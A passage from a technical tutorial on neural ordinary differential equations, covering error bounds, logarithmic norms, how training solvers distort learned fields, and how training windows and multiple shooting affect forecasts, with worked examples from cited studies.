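
The dot stands for the scalar product, which is zero for vectors at right angles. Mathematicians call μ the one-sided Lipschitz constant or, when the field is linear, the logarithmic norm. It is never larger than L, and unlike L it can be negative. Repeating the derivation with μ in place of L gives

E(T) ≤ δe^(μT) + d(e^(μT) − 1)/μ

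When μ = 0, the last term becomes dT.

For a linear field dx/dt = Ax, μ is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2. For a nonlinear field, the modeller applies the same formula to the Jacobian at each state in the region of interest and takes the largest result. For the frictionless spring, A + Aᵀ = 0, so μ = 0, consistent with the geometry.

The value of μ depends on how one measures distance. The spring with friction, dv/dt = −q − 0.2v, shows how much this matters:

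- If distance means the larger of the two differences, in position or in velocity, then μ = 1. *Symbolic dynamics for Kuramoto-Sivashinsky PDE on the line* (2017) gives the formula for this case.
- With ordinary Euclidean distance, μ = 0. A displacement purely in position does not shrink at first, because friction acts only on velocity.
- If distance means √(q² + 0.2qv + v²), applied to the differences in q and v, then every displacement shrinks at a rate of exactly 0.1, so μ = −0.1. *Euclidean Contractivity of Neural Networks with Symmetric Weights* (2023) gives the general formula for reweighted distances of this kind.

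The reweighted distance differs from the Euclidean one by only about 5 per cent, but it gives an error bound that holds however long the forecast runs. With a field error of 0.001, that bound is about 0.011. The Euclidean bound is 0.02 at T = 20 and keeps growing after that. The original Grönwall bound at T = 20 is about 3.6 million.

If the eigenvalues of the Jacobian all have negative real parts, a linear system eventually comes to rest, but the error can grow first, so μ is still needed. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (2024) explains that μ is an upper bound on those real parts, and it can be far above them. For example, if dx/dt = −x + 10y and dy/dt = −y, both eigenvalues are −1 but μ = 4, and a displacement in y grows to 3.7 times its original size before it dies away. A forecast could cross its error threshold during that growth. *Contractivity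 of neural ODEs* (2024) requires a condition on the logarithmic norm because eventual stability does not guarantee that the error shrinks steadily.

### Contracting, neutral and expanding dynamics

The three regimes correspond to negative, zero and positive μ. The table gives the shortest time in which a forecast with no initial error could reach an error of 0.1.

| Regime | μ | Largest error after time T | Time to reach 0.1 if d = 0.001 | Time to reach 0.1 if d = 0.0001 |
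|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting | −1 | d(1 − e^(−T)), which levels off at d | Never | Never |
| Neutral | 0 | dT | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expanding | 1 | d(e^T − 1) | 4.6 | 6.9 |

In a contracting system, the starting error fades and the field error leaves a constant error of d/|μ|. The forecaster can therefore tolerate a poor starting state but needs an accurate field. In a neutral system, the starting error persists unchanged, and reducing the field error tenfold makes the horizon ten times longer. The forecast in the previous section that turned 1 per cent too fast is an example of a neutral system. Its field error is 0.01, and its forecast error at first grew as dT.

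Many systems mix the regimes. For example, a stable limit cycle is contracting across the orbit and neutral along it. In a chaotic system, the growth rate varies from place to place, and μ is the worst case over the region. With the usual parameters, the Lorenz field has a Euclidean growth rate of about 14 at the origin, and trajectories on the attractor sometimes come near the origin. At that rate an error would grow more than a million-fold in one time unit, while at the average rate, the Lyapunov exponent of 0.906, it would grow by a factor of about 2.5.

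The average is better for planning. Replacing L with it in the horizon formula gives a realistic estimate for a chaotic system, as long as the errors stay small compared with the size of the attractor, but the formula no longer gives a guarantee.

### Where the field error has to stay small

The field error in step 2 of the derivation is measured at the predicted states, so d has to hold along the whole predicted path. A modeller who uses a value of d computed from the training data is assuming that the forecast stays in the region where that value applies, and the formula's result won't show if it leaves.

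We can instead subtract and add f̂(x), the learned field at the true state. This gives a bound of the same form, but d is now the field error along the true path and L is the Lipschitz constant of the learned field. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (Farenga and Manzoni, 2026) uses this version to justify training a network directly on rates of change, without running a solver. This split only partly avoids the problem, because L must hold throughout a region containing both the true and the predicted paths, so the learned field's behaviour away from the data still matters.

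The circle field with c = −0.5 in the first section is exactly right along the true path, so d = 0. But a forecast that starts slightly outside the circle escapes to infinity, and no finite L covers its path.

An escape argument can close this gap. Suppose d and L are valid everywhere within a distance R of the true path. The bound then applies for as long as the forecast stays within that distance. If the bound at time T is smaller than R, the forecast cannot have reached distance R by then, so the bound holds up to T. With d = 0.001, L = 1 and R = 0.1, the argument works up to T = 4.6. After that, the forecast may have gone beyond distance R, and a modeller needs another way to check where it is.

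Training error is usually reported as an average, while d is a maximum. Farenga and Manzoni prove a version of the bound that uses the root-mean-square field error along the true trajectory. If that error is 0.001, with L = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the guaranteed horizon falls modestly, from 4.6 to about 4.2.

With real data the true field is unknown, so the modeller has to estimate d indirectly. One way is to start the solver from each recorded state, advance it to the time of the next observation, and divide the difference between the predicted and observed states by the time step. This gives an approximate field error. Farenga and Manzoni prove a bound in terms of the sum of these one-step differences. The estimate also includes the solver's own error and is very sensitive to noise. If observations are 0.1 time units apart and each carries an independent error of about 0.01, even a perfect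 model will appear to have a field error of roughly 0.14.

Finding L for a network is harder. Janvier and colleagues note that computing it exactly is intractable in general, even for networks with two layers. Multiplying together the sizes of the weight matrices gives an upper bound, but often a very loose one. A check that takes less compute is to run the model from two starting states a tiny distance apart and plot the logarithm of their separation against time. The slope shows how fast the model amplifies errors on that path, though it does not bound their growth elsewhere.

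### The time horizon barrier

So far we have taken d as given. *Universal Approximation of Dynamical Systems by Semi-Autonomous Neural ODEs and Applications* (2024) addresses how large a network must be to keep the forecast error below a tolerance over a whole horizon T. For a network with a time input and one hidden layer of P units, some choice of weights achieves an error of at most C/√P, where C depends on the system and on T but not on P.

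Li and Matzakos find that the best available bound on C grows double exponentially in T. They call this the time horizon barrier, and it results from two effects combined. Errors grow by a factor of up to e^(LT), as in the Grönwall bound. Trajectories can also spread over a region whose width grows like e^(LT), and the network has to approximate the field across all of it. The size of the field over this region affects how steep the learned field can be, and that steepness appears in the exponent of the error growth.

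The dominant factor has the form exp(K e^(1.5LT)), where K depends on the system and tends to rise with T. Even with K fixed at 1, this is about 88 when LT = 1, 500 million when LT = 2 and 10³⁹ when LT = 3. The number of hidden units that the theorem prescribes grows as C², so the guarantee becomes useless once T exceeds a few multiples of 1/L.

Li and Matzakos caution that the best achievable error can be zero even when the bound is very large. The field dx/dt = Lx attains both the full error growth and the full spreading of trajectories, so no better general estimate of either is possible. Yet a network with two hidden units per component can represent that field exactly, with zero error at every horizon.

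No matching lower bound is known, so much smaller networks may always suffice. Li and Matzakos reduce this open question to a simpler one by proving that if two smooth systems have trajectories within ε of each other, their fields agree to within a multiple of √ε. Proving that a field is hard to approximate over the region its trajectories reach would therefore also prove that its trajectories are hard to approximate.

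The barrier gives forecasters a reason to distrust theoretical guarantees for a single network over a long horizon, but it does not show that such a network will fail. The theorem also concerns the best possible weights, which training on limited data may not find. One of the remedies Li and Matzakos develop is to restart the forecast from observed states, so that error grows over only one short window at a time.

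### Growth rates in experiments

Janvier and colleagues found cases where the model with the smaller field error had the larger forecast error. In one experiment, they simulated one body orbiting another under gravity and trained networks on 40 orbits, each cut into short segments. They ran each model for 100 time units from 100 new starting states. The network trained on two-step segments had a mean squared forecast error of about 5 × 10¹⁵, while the one trained on five-step segments had an error of 0.017, despite a slightly larger field error. They found the same reversal for a spinning rigid body and for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation.

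In all three systems, the model with the better forecasts had the more accurate Jacobian. This fits the theory, since a slightly smaller d cannot make up for a faster growth rate. However, the mean of 5 × 10¹⁵ may come from only a few runaway forecasts.

The learned field should separate trajectories about as fast as the real one does, so the goal is not to make the growth rate as small as possible. Farenga and Manzoni point out that in the simplest linear case, amplification is smallest when the learned rate is zero, which describes a system that never changes. Janvier and Meunier add that constraints forcing trajectories together suit systems that settle to rest, but not chaotic ones. Ordinary training may not produce the right rate. According to *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025), it generally does not keep the one-sided growth rate moderate,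 and the paper's method replaces the trained weight matrix with a nearby one that has a prescribed rate.

Li and Matzakos measured error growth on a frictionless pendulum, dq/dt = v and dv/dt = −sin q. They trained a single network on the whole period from time 0 to 10 and recorded its worst error over a grid of 25 starting states. The error grew roughly as e^(0.39t), with a correlation of 0.88 over the growth phase, then levelled off at the scale of the motion. The growth occurred inside the training window, so it was not a failure of extrapolation. The pendulum's Lipschitz constant of 1 would allow the error to grow 22,000-fold in 10 time units, compared with about 49-fold at the measured rate.

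An exponential rate is surprising here because a frictionless pendulum is not chaotic. Two ordinary swings of slightly different size drift apart only in proportion to time. The grid of starting states, which covers positions and velocities from −2 to 2, may explain the exponential rate. If the grid is evenly spaced, it includes two states, at q = 0 and v = ±2, with exactly the energy needed to reach the upright position. Near that position, small displacements grow like e^t, and a tiny error can determine whether the pendulum goes over the top or falls back. Li and Matzakos did not report results for these two states separately, so the figure of 0.39 may not apply to pendulums in general.

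Their second pendulum test shows how loose a bound based on network weights can be. They ran eight networks in succession up to time 10, each starting from the state the previous one predicted. The weights gave a Lipschitz bound of 29, and the corresponding bound on the forecast error was near 10⁸⁹, while the actual error was 3.74.

Error grew slowly in *Solving the Quantum Many-Body Hamiltonian Learning Problem with Neural Differential Equations* (Heightman, Jiang and Acín, 2024), which modeled simulated chains of three to eight quantum spins, tiny magnets that influence one another. Each model combined an assumed physical law with a neural network correction. The models trained on measurements up to time 1, then forecast up to time 20 from new starting states.

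Heightman and colleagues measured error as infidelity, which is 0 when the predicted and true quantum states are identical and 1 when they are completely distinct. Up to 20 times the training time, infidelity grew more slowly than quadratically, as a power of time with exponents between about 1.3 and 1.76. For chains of eight spins, the fitted curves give infidelities of roughly 0.02 to 0.12 at 20 times the training time, depending on the system.

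The neutral regime explains this well. An isolated quantum system, like the frictionless spring, preserves the distance between any two states as they evolve. As long as the field error stays bounded, the distance between the predicted and true states should therefore grow at most in proportion to time. For small errors, infidelity behaves like the square of that distance, so it should grow at most quadratically. Because this limit follows from the physics of these systems, the same method could not be expected to produce such slow growth on a chaotic system like Lorenz's. Heightman and colleagues, who propose the exponent as a benchmark for comparing learning methods, instead regard its range as a property of the method rather than of the systems tested.

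## Checking the numerical solver used in training

Part of the field error d in the previous section can come from the solver used during training. The training loss depends on the solver's output, including its errors, so training produces a field that gives the right answers with that solver and step size. If the steps are coarse, the learned field can have far too much damping, or can make an oscillation grow when the real one decays, and still fit the data perfectly.

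### One oscillation, four solvers

We can describe a decaying oscillation with a single complex number z that obeys dz/dt = λz. The real part of λ is the growth rate, which is negative when the oscillation decays, and the imaginary part is the angular speed. Take λ = −0.1 + 1.0i, which is almost exactly the spring with friction from the first section, and record z once per time unit. From one observation to the next, the true system multiplies z by

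e^λ = e^(−0.1)(cos 1 + i sin 1) = 0.489 + 0.761i

A solver with step h also multiplies z by a fixed factor at each step, R(hλ). Forward Euler, the simple method from the first section, adds h times the current rate of change, so its factor is 1 + hλ. To fit the data with one step per observation, training has to find a learned rate λ̂ that satisfies

R(hλ̂) = e^(hλ)

*Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems* (Lu and Tsai, 2025) proves that, for each of the common one-step solvers it studies, this equation has a solution that brings the loss to exactly zero. For forward Euler with h = 1, the equation is 1 + λ̂ = 0.489 + 0.761i, so λ̂ = −0.511 + 0.761i, and the learned damping is five times too strong.

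Implicit Euler uses the rate of change at the end of the step instead of the start. Implicit midpoint uses the rate at the state halfway between the start and end states. RK4, the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, combines four evaluations of the field per step. The last column of the table gives the size of the oscillation after 6.28 time units when an accurate solver integrates the learned field from an initial size of 1. The true size is 0.53.

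| Solver used in training | R(z) | Learned rate | Size after 6.28 time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler | 1 + z | −0.511 + 0.761i | 0.04 |
| Implicit Euler | 1/(1 − z) | +0.403 + 0.930i | 12.6 |
| Implicit midpoint | (1 + z/2)/(1 − z/2) | −0.130 + 1.089i | 0.44 |
| RK4 | 1 + z + z²/2 + z³/6 + z⁴/24 | −0.097 + 1.009i | 0.54 |

All four fits pass through every sample, but their learned rates differ because each has to cancel its solver's error. Forward Euler moves in a straight line along the arrow at the start of the step. On a circular path, this lands slightly outside the circle, so the learned field has to point slightly inwards to compensate. Implicit Euler errs inwards, so its learned field has to point outwards. Engineers value implicit Euler because its forecasts rarely blow up, but Lu and Tsai conclude that this property makes it the worst choice for learning a field from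 data.

For small steps and weak damping, training with forward Euler adds a false damping rate of about hω²/2 to the learned model, where h is the step size and ω is the angular speed. Training with implicit Euler adds false growth at the same rate. On the spring with friction, implicit Euler therefore turns decay into growth once the step exceeds about 0.2, even though a step of 0.2 still gives about 30 steps per cycle.

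Lu and Tsai found the same effect when they estimated physical coefficients for a substance that drifts and spreads out. The true diffusion coefficient was 0.01. With about 50 steps per oscillation, implicit Euler gave −0.0100, which would make the substance concentrate instead of spreading. Forward Euler gave 0.0299 and implicit midpoint gave 0.0100. With steps ten times smaller, both Euler methods were still about 20 per cent off.

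### Why a higher-order method can still fail

RK4 did well in the table, but it can also turn decay into growth. On their project page, Lu and Tsai fitted a damped oscillation using RK4 with a step of 1 and learned a rate of about 0.105 + 1.927i. Working backwards through RK4's factor gives a true rate of about −0.1 + 2.0i. The learned frequency is only 4 per cent too low, but the oscillation grows about as fast as it should shrink. When they integrated the learned field at the training step, the trajectory passed through all the data, but at a step a hundred times smaller it spiralled outwards.

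A higher-order explicit method can admit more wrong solutions, partly because the equation for the learned rate has a higher degree. The equation is linear for forward Euler and has one solution, but it is quartic for RK4 and generally has four. In the worked example above, one of the other RK4 solutions is about −0.27 − 2.90i. A field with that rate rotates in the wrong direction at nearly three times the true speed and still fits every sample.

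The second reason is the shape of the solver's stability region, the set of hλ̂ values for which the size of R(hλ̂) is at most 1. If the data decay, the size must be below 1, so hλ̂ must lie inside this region. Forward Euler's region is a disc entirely on the damped side, where the real part is negative, so a model trained with it cannot learn growth from decaying data. RK4's region extends into the growing side, so training with RK4 can produce a growing model from decaying data. The region for implicit midpoint is exactly the damped half of the plane, so the learned rate always has the correct sign of damping.

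When the solver takes several steps between observations, additional learned equations can fit the same data. *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two forward Euler steps per observation. With steps of 0.5, learned rates of −0.1 and −3.9 produce identical fits. The smaller the step, the further these extra solutions lie from the true rate. Zhu and colleagues exclude them from their theory by assuming that the field is smooth and bounded, and conjecture that ordinary training avoids them because networks tend to learn slowly varying functions first.

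If training finds the solution nearest the truth, smaller steps and higher-order solvers make the learned field more accurate. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error in the learned field is at most Ch^p plus a term for imperfect training, where h is the step size, p is the order of the solver and C depends on the system. Halving the step roughly halves the solver's contribution for forward Euler and cuts it to about a sixteenth for RK4. When they trained networks on a pendulum at various step sizes, the error scaled as h^1.01 for forward Euler and h^1.97 for a second-order method, close to the predicted exponents of 1 and 2.

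Lu and Tsai warn that neither smaller steps nor a higher-order explicit method removes the problem in general. This is true at around three steps per turn, as in their RK4 example, but too pessimistic for most training. For an undamped oscillation with 20 steps per turn, a field trained with forward Euler would shrink the oscillation to 37 per cent of its size every turn, while one trained with RK4 would make it grow by about 0.01 per cent per turn. A field trained with implicit midpoint would keep the size constant but make the oscillation turn 0.8 per cent too fast, compared with 0.008 per cent for RK4. Even a small speed error adds up over a long forecast, so RK4 may well be the better choice at fine steps.

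### The predator-prey experiment

Lu and Tsai also trained neural networks on the predator-prey equations, in which populations cycle along closed orbits. Their project page shows a network trained with RK4 on three of these orbits. It fits the samples very well, but when an accurate solver integrates it, its trajectories spiral inwards, as if the populations were settling down. A network trained with implicit midpoint keeps the orbit closed.

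The solver may not explain these spirals. When a field is trained through RK4 on an undamped oscillation, the solution nearest the true field should make the oscillation grow very slightly, so the spirals should go outwards. Lu and Tsai sampled every 0.1 or 0.01 time units in their paper's predator-prey tests, and even at 0.1, the predicted growth rate for small cycles is below one part in ten million per time unit. Incomplete training is another possible cause, since they stopped training in those tests once the mean squared error reached 10⁻⁴, and a small remaining error can build up from cycle to cycle.

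The paper's tests compare implicit Euler with implicit midpoint and a closely related solver, and their results agree better with the theory. Training with implicit Euler produced outward spirals at both sampling intervals. Training with the other two solvers preserved the training orbit, but trajectories from other starting points spiralled towards it. Even with a better solver, the network turned one of many neutral orbits into a limit cycle, like those in the fields with positive c in the first section.

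### Rerunning the field with a smaller step

This check needs no new data or training:

1. Integrate the trained field over the whole forecast horizon with the solver and step used in training.
2. Repeat the run with the same weights and starting state but a step ten times smaller, then a hundred times smaller. With an adaptive solver, which chooses its own steps to meet an error tolerance, tighten the tolerance instead.
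3. Once further reductions make no difference, compare the result with the original run.

If the two runs differ by more than the acceptable forecast error, the learned field depends on the training solver. If they agree, a bad forecast has another cause. In a chaotic system, numerical differences also grow, so the comparison is useful only over the first few Lyapunov times.

The idea goes back at least to *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (Ott, Hennig and colleagues, 2020), which used neural ODEs mainly to classify images and other data. Accuracy dropped sharply when models trained with coarse solver steps were run with a more accurate solver. When the solver steps used in training were below a critical size, which differed between data sets, the switch made no clear difference. The paper proposes comparing the two solvers every 50 training iterations and shrinking the solver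 step whenever the more accurate one does significantly worse.

Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics*, turned the comparison into a convergence test for forecasts. They ran each trained model on held-out trajectories with many step sizes, both larger and smaller than the training step, and plotted the error against the step size. A model passed if its error levelled off at small steps near its value at the training step, and failed if its error was low at the training step but much higher at smaller ones. The difference was usually obvious, because failing models had errors orders of magnitude larger.

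Krishnapriyan and colleagues' simplest test was a frictionless oscillator sampled every 0.1 time units. The network trained with forward Euler failed, and the one trained with RK4 passed. The formula from the start of this section explains the failure, because it predicts that a network trained with forward Euler will learn a false damping rate of 0.05, which reduces the amplitude by more than a quarter each cycle. They got the same result for a pendulum, a stiff version of the pendulum, a predator-prey system and a simulated fluid flow. The RK4-trained pendulum network also forecast well from new starting states with a time step one-hundredth of the training step, while the Euler-trained network soon left the true trajectories.

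These results do not contradict Lu and Tsai's RK4 failure, because the oscillator test had about 63 steps per turn and theirs had about three. The effect also occurs without neural networks. Krishnapriyan and colleagues repeated the test with SINDy, a method that builds an equation from a list of candidate terms. SINDy failed the test when they estimated rates of change by subtracting neighbouring observations, but passed when they used a more accurate formula that uses five observation times.

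Krishnapriyan and colleagues also showed how to measure the solver's contribution for a simple linear equation. At the step size used in training, the solver's error cancels, so the forecast error reflects only imperfect training. At very small steps, the forecast error also includes the distortion the solver caused. The difference between the two forecast errors therefore estimates that distortion. They caution that passing the test shows only that the model has learned some continuous system, which may not be the true one.

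On a linear system with noise-free data, forecasting with the same solver and step used in training gives the right answer at every sampling time, even when the learned rate is badly wrong. Switching to a finer solver to improve accuracy will make such a forecast worse. But Lu and Tsai warn that on nonlinear systems, keeping the training solver is no longer safe for starting states outside the training set.

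A learned model can fail even on a linear system if the solver computes each state from several earlier ones. The leapfrog method, which uses the last two states, can produce a spurious oscillation that grows while the true one decays. In one of Lu and Tsai's noisy tests, this oscillation began at less than one hundred-thousandth of the signal but grew by 16 per cent per step and eventually dominated the forecast.

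### The Hodgkin–Huxley comparison

*Physics-Informed Neural ODEs with Scale-Aware Residuals for Learning Stiff Biophysical Dynamics* (Kainth, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) compares solvers on a harder problem, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how a nerve cell fires electrical spikes. The state consists of the cell's voltage and three gating variables, which are fractions of open ion channels and so must lie between 0 and 1. The system is stiff, meaning some parts change much faster than others, so an explicit solver must take very small steps to stay stable.

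The researchers simulated the cell for 100 ms, added noise and trained networks on the first 14.68 ms, which covered one oscillation and contained 1,468 observations. They then ran the trained models to 100 ms, or about seven spikes, with three solvers. Heun's method is a simple second-order explicit solver, Tsit5 is an adaptive explicit Runge–Kutta method, and Rodas5P is designed for stiff systems. The voltage collapsed to small fluctuations with Heun, and the spikes faded with Tsit5. The cell kept firing longer with Rodas5P, but its spikes still became irregular and weaker. With all three solvers, the forecasts did not reproduce the true limit cycle, and the gating variables left their permitted range.

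Kainth and colleagues conclude that the choice of solver strongly affects stability and accuracy, but their numbers support this less than their plots do. When the inputs and outputs were rescaled to comparable sizes, the typical voltage error was 18.4 mV with Rodas5P and 16.7 mV with Tsit5. The spike-detection scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.44 and 0.40 respectively. The Heun results are hard to compare because their row in the published table seems to have shifted by a column.

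The study also does not show whether the training solver distorted the learned fields, because it did not rerun each field at successively smaller steps. All three solvers failed, which suggests a shared cause. Two candidates, both discussed in the first section, are using time as a network input and training on only a single oscillation.

To fix this, the researchers added a second loss that penalises differences between the network's rates of change and those given by the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. Voltage changes much more than the gating variables and would dominate this loss, so they divided each difference by the standard deviation of that variable's rate of change in the training data. Trained with both losses and Heun's method, the model had a voltage error of 3.1 mV, a spike score of 0.98 and spike times that were off by only 0.27 ms on average.

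This is a large improvement, but it required the complete true equations, which a modeller could have simulated directly. Without the equation-based loss, the model produced no valid spikes after the training window. Kainth and colleagues did not test a neural ODE with the same loss but no rescaling, so it is unclear how much the rescaling helped. Their results do show that the method of computing training gradients matters in stiff systems. The improved model also stopped spiking when they computed gradients by solving the state equations backwards in time, but it worked when they interpolated the stored forward trajectory instead.

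### When an implicit solver is worth the cost

Implicit solvers are expensive because the new state appears on both sides of the equation. With implicit midpoint, for example, the solver has to find the x_new that satisfies

x_new = x_old + h f((x_old + x_new)/2)

Solving an implicit step usually takes several evaluations of the network, and training has to differentiate through the result. *Implementation and (Inverse Modified) Error Analysis for implicitly-templated ODE-nets* (2023) reduces this computation by adapting the number of iterations during training. If the data contain the full state with little noise, and one step spans each interval between observations, a modeller can avoid the iterations by substituting the recorded states into both sides of the step equation. Fitting f is then an ordinary regression.

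For stiff systems, the extra computation of an implicit method is often unavoidable, and the choice of method matters. *Training Stiff Neural Ordinary Differential Equations with Explicit Exponential Integration Methods* (2024) found that implicit Euler needed very small steps and an impractically large number of observations, while Radau IIA, a higher-order implicit method, worked with the largest steps. Implicit midpoint preserves the sign of damping, but for a purely decaying component it cannot learn a rate faster than 2/h, where h is the step size. With a step of 1, a true decay rate of 5 would be learned as 1.97.

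Implicit methods can also slow training. *The Vanishing Gradient Problem for Stiff Neural Differential Equations* (2025) shows that they can make the gradients of fast-decaying components almost vanish. With implicit Euler and hλ̂ = −100, for instance, a small change in hλ̂ changes the one-step factor by only about a ten-thousandth as much, so the optimiser receives a very small gradient. The paper also notes that a network can become stiff during training even when the real system is not.

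One compromise is to treat only part of the field implicitly. *Semi-Implicit Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2024) presents a method that splits the field into a linear part and a nonlinear part. The method typically allows steps about a hundred times larger than explicit Runge–Kutta methods do. The paper advises against using it for non-stiff problems, where explicit methods can be more efficient.

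For non-stiff systems, the precaution that takes the least computation is usually to keep RK4 and take several solver steps between observations. About 20 steps per cycle of the fastest oscillation is a reasonable start, which the rerun test can then check. Many modellers already use adaptive explicit solvers, which *Proximal Implicit ODE Solvers for Accelerating Learning Neural ODEs* (2022) describes as the default for neural ODEs at the time. With a tight tolerance, these solvers should cause little distortion, although Zhu and colleagues' error bound does not cover them.

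*Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (2026) points out that an explicit Runge–Kutta method leaves a state unchanged wherever the field is zero, whatever the step size. An equilibrium built into the network therefore stays in the right place during training. But the solver can still affect whether nearby trajectories approach it or move away. Implicit midpoint is most useful when the observations are sparse, small steps take too much computation, and the sign of the damping matters more than the exact speed.

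## Choosing the training window and restarting from data

Even with an accurate solver, a learned field depends on how much of the system's behaviour the data cover and how training uses the data. A short training window can leave the field underdetermined, as in the circle example in the first section. A long window contains more information, but a loss computed over a single long trajectory is hard to minimise. Most remedies keep the long record but cut it into segments, so the solver runs for only a short time before restarting from data.

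### Why a long trajectory is hard to fit

Suppose a modeller knows everything about the frictionless spring except its angular speed, whose true value is 1. If the model's speed is wrong by Δ and the data cover times 0 to T, the mean squared distance between predicted and recorded states is

L = 2 − 2 sin(ΔT)/(ΔT)

This loss decreases steadily toward the correct answer only from guesses within about 4.5/T of it. That range is 0.72 for a record of one turn, so most sensible guesses will work, but only 0.072 for ten turns. From a guess outside this range, training can stop in one of many shallow local minima, where the model has slipped by a turn or more and matches the data only in places.

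Near the correct speed, the loss is about (ΔT)²/3, where Δ is the error in speed and T is the length of the record. A record ten times as long therefore makes the loss a hundred times more sensitive to a small error in speed. The longer record determines the speed much more precisely, but only if training starts close enough to the correct speed to find it.

*Homotopy-based training of NeuralODEs for accurate dynamics discovery* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in neural ODEs. It plots the loss against the network's weights for predator-prey records lasting 3.1, 6.1 and 9.1 time units. The loss surface is smooth for the shortest record and has a steep cliff for the longest.

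Chaos makes the problem worse, because a small change in a weight alters the state early in the trajectory and the alteration then grows like any other error. *Data-driven Random-feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that on data from a chaotic system, the gradient of a neural ODE's loss grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory, whichever solver is used. Over ten Lyapunov times the gradient grows by a factor of about 22,000, and a single update can move the weights far from a good solution. In strongly contracting systems, the effect of early states fades instead, and Farenga and Manzoni show that gradients can vanish exponentially fast.

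### How much of the system the record should cover

When Ko and colleagues trained neural ODEs on the shortest of their three records, every training method reached a low fitting error but produced forecasts that diverged. That record did not contain a full oscillation, so it did not show that the populations repeat. Once the record covered a full oscillation, multiple shooting and homotopy, which avoid fitting one long trajectory, gave stable forecasts. Ordinary training got worse as the record grew. The other two methods trained much smaller networks to the same accuracy as a larger one trained in the ordinary way, so network size was not the cause.

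Grigorian, George and Arridge (2024), in *Learning Governing Equations of Unobserved States in Dynamical Systems*, compared three window lengths for models that were part equation and part network. In a system of three interacting species, they hid the data for the middle species and replaced its equation with a network. They tried windows of 2.0, 3.25 and 4.5 time units, and the longest, which covered about one full cycle, gave the best forecasts. On a five-variable version of the Lorenz system, with windows of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, longer windows again gave better forecasts at first. By time 6 the errors were similar for all three, as expected once chaos has separated every forecast from the truth.

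The comparison slightly favors the longer windows, because at time 5 a model trained to 4.5 has been forecasting for only 0.5 time units, while one trained to 2.0 has been forecasting for 3. Grigorian and colleagues also used the short window to search for a simple formula that reproduced the network's output over the first 2 time units. Because they considered only short algebraic expressions, less than half a cycle was enough to recover the missing equation almost exactly. With that formula in place of the network, the forecast stayed accurate to time 20.

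The best evidence from real measurements comes from Hadzhamolla, Stasik and Riemer-Sørensen (2026), in *Virtual Temperature Sensors in Power Transformers Using Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. They modelled temperatures inside 15 transformers on the Norwegian grid, with readings every 15 minutes, and forecast from one day to one year ahead. The model received the measured electrical load and air temperature throughout the forecast, so it had to predict only the transformer's response. They scored the forecasts by R², the share of the temperature variation that a forecast explains. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average temperature of the test period, and negative values are worse.

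| Length of training record | Median R² | Median absolute error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | −3.29 | 4.55 |
| 1 month | −0.75 | 2.41 |
| 3 months | 0.39 | 2.07 |
| 6 months | 0.27 | 1.92 |
| 9 months | 0.38 | 1.83 |
| 1 year | 0.52 | 1.73 |
| 1.5 years | 0.19 | 1.99 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 1.96 |

Hadzhamolla and colleagues say that R² rises monotonically from 0.387 at three months to 0.521 at a year, but in their results it dips at six months. The absolute error, though, falls steadily up to a year. R² is erratic partly because it depends on how much the temperature varies during the test. One-day forecasts had the smallest errors in the study, 1.52°C, but their median R² was −1.74, presumably because temperatures change little in a day.

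The large improvement between one month and three is harder to dismiss. With a week of training data, 16 of 105 forecasts had an R² below −100, meaning they had diverged completely. Hadzhamolla and colleagues attribute the three-month threshold to the seasons, since Norwegian air temperatures differ by up to 30°C between winter and summer. The solver never ran for more than two days at a time during training, however long the record was. Longer records therefore helped because they covered more conditions, and the modellers could benefit from them without fitting a year-long trajectory.

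### One-step and full-trajectory fitting

The simplest way to use short segments is to start from the recorded states:

1. Take many recorded states as starting points.
2. From each one, run the solver for H observation intervals.
3. Compare the H predicted states with the recorded ones and average the squared errors.
4. Adjust the weights and repeat.

With H = 1 this is one-step fitting. With one starting point and H equal to the length of the record, it is the full-trajectory fitting described in the first section.

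*Horizon Selection in Physics-Enhanced Neural ODEs* (Montecchio, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) connects this choice to an older debate in control engineering. One step of an explicit solver is a formula that predicts the next observation from the current one. Engineers have long fitted such formulas by minimising either the one-step error or the simulation error, which is the error when the model runs on its own predictions. Raising H moves neural ODE training from minimising one-step error towards minimising simulation error.

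One-step fitting takes little computation. The segments are independent, so a computer can process them in parallel, and no gradient passes through a long chain of steps. If the formula is linear in its parameters, the loss has no false minima. One-step fitting therefore avoids irregular losses and exploding gradients, but its result is sensitive to noise in the starting states.

The frictionless spring shows how sensitive one-step training is to noise. Suppose we sample it every 0.1 time units, add noise equal to 10 per cent of each component's standard deviation, and fit a linear one-step model by least squares. The noise makes the recorded states slightly more spread out than the true ones, so the best fit shrinks every prediction by a factor of 1.01. This amounts to a false damping rate of 0.1, as strong as the real friction in the damped spring, and the forecast loses nearly half its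 amplitude every cycle. With H = 10 the false damping falls to about 0.014, because shrinking the first step would also make the next nine less accurate.

A longer H also helps when the model's form is wrong. Montecchio and colleagues modelled an electric motor with an unknown resistance and a small network for its magnetic behaviour. Neither their simulated motor nor the real one fitted the model's assumptions exactly, and one-step fitting could give the wrong resistance. Longer horizons reduced this bias but gave the loss more false minima. They recommend choosing H by the model's purpose. A controller that receives a new measurement at every step needs only a good one-step model, but a model used for long forecasts has to run on its own predictions and should be trained that way.

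Many modellers compromise by increasing H during training. Hadzhamolla and colleagues increased it from 5 steps (1.25 hours) to 192. A related scheme fits the beginning of the record first and then extends the fit towards the end. Persson, Fabrini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Multiple Shooting for Robust Training of Neural and Universal Differential Equations* that if the beginning is not typical of the whole record, the network overfits it and has to unlearn that fit later.

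### Multiple shooting

Multiple shooting deals with noisy starting states by estimating them:

1. Cut the record into segments.
2. Give each segment i its own starting state sᵢ, and treat these states as unknowns to fit along with the weights.
3. Integrate the field over each segment from sᵢ.
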